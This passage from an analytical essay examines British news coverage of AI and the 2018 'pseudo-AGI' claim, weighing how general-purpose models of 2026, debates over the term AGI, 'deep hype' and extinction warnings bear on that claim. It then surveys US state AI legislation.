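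Research on how people respond to particular wordings is more directly relevant. Choi (2024), as summarised by Nkoala and colleagues, found that people judged the risks of AI to be more severe when a text placed AI's effects in the near rather than the distant future. The way a text handles time can therefore change what people think of AI, as the British argument requires. But Choi's result concerns the severity of risks, and the same wording might not affect how many problems people expect AI to solve.

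Inie (2024), whom Ryazanov and colleagues cite, asked members of the public about descriptions that give AI human qualities, and found that such language did not necessarily make people trust the technology more. "AI doctor" headlines may therefore not always increase readers' trust. However, trust is different from expectation, since someone can expect a machine to be very capable and still not want to be treated by it.

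Allaham and colleagues note that news has more influence on opinion about new technologies because ordinary people have little experience of them. By that reasoning, AI coverage was more likely to shape expectations in 2018, before chatbots were widely used, than it is now. A survey conducted now could not establish what British readers expected then, and its answers would reflect both the news and the AI products people have since tried.

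## Does the idea still fit now that AI models are general-purpose?

In 2018, readers of AI news could get the impression that AI had broad abilities only by combining reports about separate products. By late 2026, a single model could do many kinds of work. Most such models are large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and people direct in ordinary language.

Some results from autumn 2026 give an idea of the range. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes.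 The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

These models are not narrow AI, and the name "pseudo-AGI" fits them less well than it fitted the products of 2018, because one system now has much of the breadth. Success at one task is also better evidence than it used to be that a system can do others. If a model can write software and prove theorems, it is reasonable to try it on a tax return, though it may get the return wrong. The claim that AI can solve "nearly any problem" is still a very large one. Hospital waiting lists, for example, depend on beds, staff and budgets, which a model that proves theorems doesn't supply.

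### Were the 2018 expectations right after all?

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's complaint in the factsheet was largely that outlets repeated companies' claims for the AI of the time. Today's general-purpose models cannot make those claims accurate, so they do not show that British journalists were right about AI and their critics wrong. If a newspaper in 1900 had reported that gliders could carry passengers across the Atlantic, the arrival of airliners would not have made the report true. Companies also did not produce today's models by joining the products of 2018 together.

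Given later progress, someone who thought in 2018 that AI would soon help with programming, mathematics and robotics now looks better informed than someone who thought it would remain a set of single-purpose tools. But if the first person's only evidence was a tumour detector and a coffee drone, a good deal of their success was luck. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's account of how journalists built up the expectation does not depend on whether the forecasts came true. However, their word "pseudo" suggests that the generality was not real, which was safer to suggest in 2018 than it is now.

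The case against relying on industry sources also still holds. A reporter in 2018 could not tell which companies' promises would come true, and even executives whose forecasts proved correct had something to sell. However, if people inside AI companies foresaw progress that outsiders missed, a reporter who avoided them would have misinformed readers. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. A reporter can allow for both the knowledge and the bias of insiders by asking them for forecasts specific enough to check later, and by asking someone else what could go wrong.

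### Present products and future machines

Much of the current argument about AI news is between people talking about different kinds of story. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) distinguish two kinds in *Strong and weak AI narratives*. Strong AI narratives attribute humanlike or superhuman abilities to AI, as in predictions of superintelligence or claims that a chatbot is conscious. Weak AI narratives are about how existing systems work and how they affect people's lives. "Weak" describes the technology, so a weak AI narrative, such as a story about biased recruitment software, can still matter a great deal.

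Nielsen's 2024 commentary is mainly about weak AI narratives. Nielsen argues that coverage is mostly led by industry and often takes companies' claims at face value. The best reason to believe this is the amount of research behind it. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen knew that many technologists have the opposite impression and complain privately about relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Nielsen thinks such stories exist but do not dominate.

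Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, as Nielsen acknowledged. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher whom Nielsen cites on the "AI panic", presses this objection in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. In Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Coverage was unusually excitable in those months, and the study looked only at headlines. Still, Nielsen's description is more likely to be accurate for the years before ChatGPT than for those after it.

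Shakeel Hashim, who works at Tarbell, an organisation that funds reporting on AI, wrote *The media reckons with AGI* as a prediction for 2025 for Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism. Hashim urges newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt, expand their AI coverage, and examine what AGI would mean for policing, war and inequality. The strongest argument is about democracy. If companies are sincerely trying to build AGI and journalists treat the attempt as a joke, the companies will make decisions for everyone with little public scrutiny.

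Hashim and Nielsen can both be right, since a newspaper can be too trusting about a company's new product and too dismissive of what the company might build in five years. The remedies for these two faults overlap, because scrutinising a company's plans requires sources outside the company.

In *Q&A* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview, the technology critic Max Read told journalists to drop the term AGI, which is nearly the opposite advice. He objected that the term has no widely accepted definition for measuring whether AGI has arrived, and that using it helps companies raise money. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Hanna and Bender similarly argue that definitions vary to suit the people supposedly building AGI.

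Hashim's own article describes AGI in two different ways. It first defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people "across a wide range of cognitive tasks", and later says companies are trying to build computers that can do everything humans can. Hashim wrote that many people at those companies expected to succeed within two years, which have now passed. They have a respectable case that they succeeded by the first description, but Astra's 39 failed attempts with the simulated robot show that they were wrong by the second. Still, an editor who had dismissed the whole subject as marketing would have been badly prepared for what AI did in mathematics in 2026.

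Read did not ask journalists to deny that AI works, and much reporting would be clearer without the term "AGI". A reader learns more from "the model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts" than from "AGI is near". But reporters cannot avoid a word that politicians use. Fortune (2026) described lawmakers in London as alarmed about AGI, which it said could be as little as three years away. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading the effort through the campaign group ControlAI. British readers no longer have to infer the idea of a general problem-solver from scattered product stories, because public figures now discuss AGI by name.

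General-purpose models also make Bory and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong AI narratives harder to apply. In 2024 they classed every existing system as weak AI, including language models. A report on a current model that writes software and controls a robot therefore counts as a weak AI narrative, because the model exists, yet it describes a range of abilities once found in strong AI narratives. It is still useful to ask whether a story concerns a present or future system, but the answer no longer shows whether the system is narrow.

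### AGI as "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the most sweeping criticism of strong AI narratives. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now, and money and attention keep coming. A narrowly defined product such as insulin has trouble recovering from failure, but when a technology's uses are left vague, its promoters can replace a failed promise with a new one. The expectation of a pseudo-AGI is similarly open-ended, which could help explain how it outlives individual products.

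Belsunces Gonçalves supports the argument with AI leaders' shifting dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or much later. Altman's and Amodei's predictions are hard to hold them to. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a firmer test for AGI, at least $100 billion in profits, but that measures commercial success rather than intelligence.

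Not every forecast is so hard to test, since Legg's estimate has a date and anyone can check it in 2028. In 2025, Belsunces Gonçalves also described AGI as almost entirely speculative and not rooted in empirical scientific progress. That claim is much harder to defend after the results of autumn 2026, which are empirical progress towards generality even if they fall short of AGI. It is also difficult to say what would be evidence against deep hype, because hope, fear, imminence and delay all count as signs of it. The paper is theoretical and based on selected statements by AGI's promoters, so it cannot establish how much of the enthusiasm is unfounded.

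### Reporting warnings of extinction

The dispute is angriest over existential risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of the company's IPO.

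The journalist Karl Bode (2026) took the second view of such warnings, arguing in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that doomsday stories help companies overstate what their software can do and distract the public from pollution, lost work and the automation of already broken services. His first point resembles the one about Musk's warnings in 2018, that a frightening forecast also advertises the technology's power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Belsunces Gonçalves calls extinction fears "wishful worries", meaning imagined threats that overshadow present ones.

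A warning can serve a company's interests, as Bode says, and still be sincere and true. Bode also attacks the idea that software has become conscious and is about to kill everyone, whereas the fears Axios reported were chiefly about people misusing AI and about losing control of more capable systems. Similar estimates had circulated for years, including one of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom Hashim counts among the independent scientists. Such warnings would also be risky marketing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette executives who met in 1953 and chose to call for more research rather than admit that smoking was dangerous. The cigarette companies had a plain reason to do this, since people who hear that a product may kill them tend to want it banned. Senator Bernie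 Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

In the Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt instead traces much of the alarm to two overlapping movements: rationality, which aims to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does most good. Wealthy donors have funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, and reporters seldom mention them. News outlets also have an incentive to publish alarming stories. A *Guardian* writer said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds their work. This is sound advice, and it applies equally to a chief executive promising a cure for cancer, although knowing who paid for an argument does not settle whether it is correct.

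Both sides accuse journalists of false balance. Hashim compares AGI to climate change, where reporters gave doubters equal space for decades despite the scientific consensus. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, complains that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky also co-founded a research institute in 2000 and is among the best-known writers on AI risk. A charge of false balance makes sense only if the evidence clearly favours one side. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe the plausibility of AI escaping human control as "highly contested". Until that changes, reporting the disagreement is accurate, provided that readers also learn each side's reasons.

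The numbers need explaining too. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Most readers will take it as literally as a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

### What the authors did next

Brennen, who now publishes as Scott Babwah Brennen, directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University and writes mainly about American state law. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws that states had enacted by 1 July, compared with 121 and 27 by the same date in 2025. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, received the most attention, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws. States also restricted health insurers' use of AI and pricing that software adjusts from moment to moment.

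Most of these laws deal with one use of AI at a time. Bory and colleagues saw the same pattern in European policy. Officials introduced AI in grand terms, with one draft report comparing it to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire, but then wrote rules for particular uses. Laws on the most advanced models are an exception, because they apply to a general system whatever people use it for. Babwah Brennen found that Democratic-led states were slowly advancing such laws, including an Illinois bill requiring yearly outside audits.

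Brennen does not appear to have revisited the claim about a pseudo-AGI. CSMaP's *Scott Babwah Brennen* lists work from December 2024 to December 2025, including reports on state law, chatbots and energy regulators, but nothing on the subject, and a search for the phrase found no later work in which he returned to it. The closest item is an August 2025 essay arguing that misinformation researchers had overstated the role of online falsehoods in politics and ignored much of what is known about how communication works. Nielsen quoted the pseudo-AGI line in the 2024 commentary as a finding about British coverage, but did not reconsider it in light of general-purpose models.
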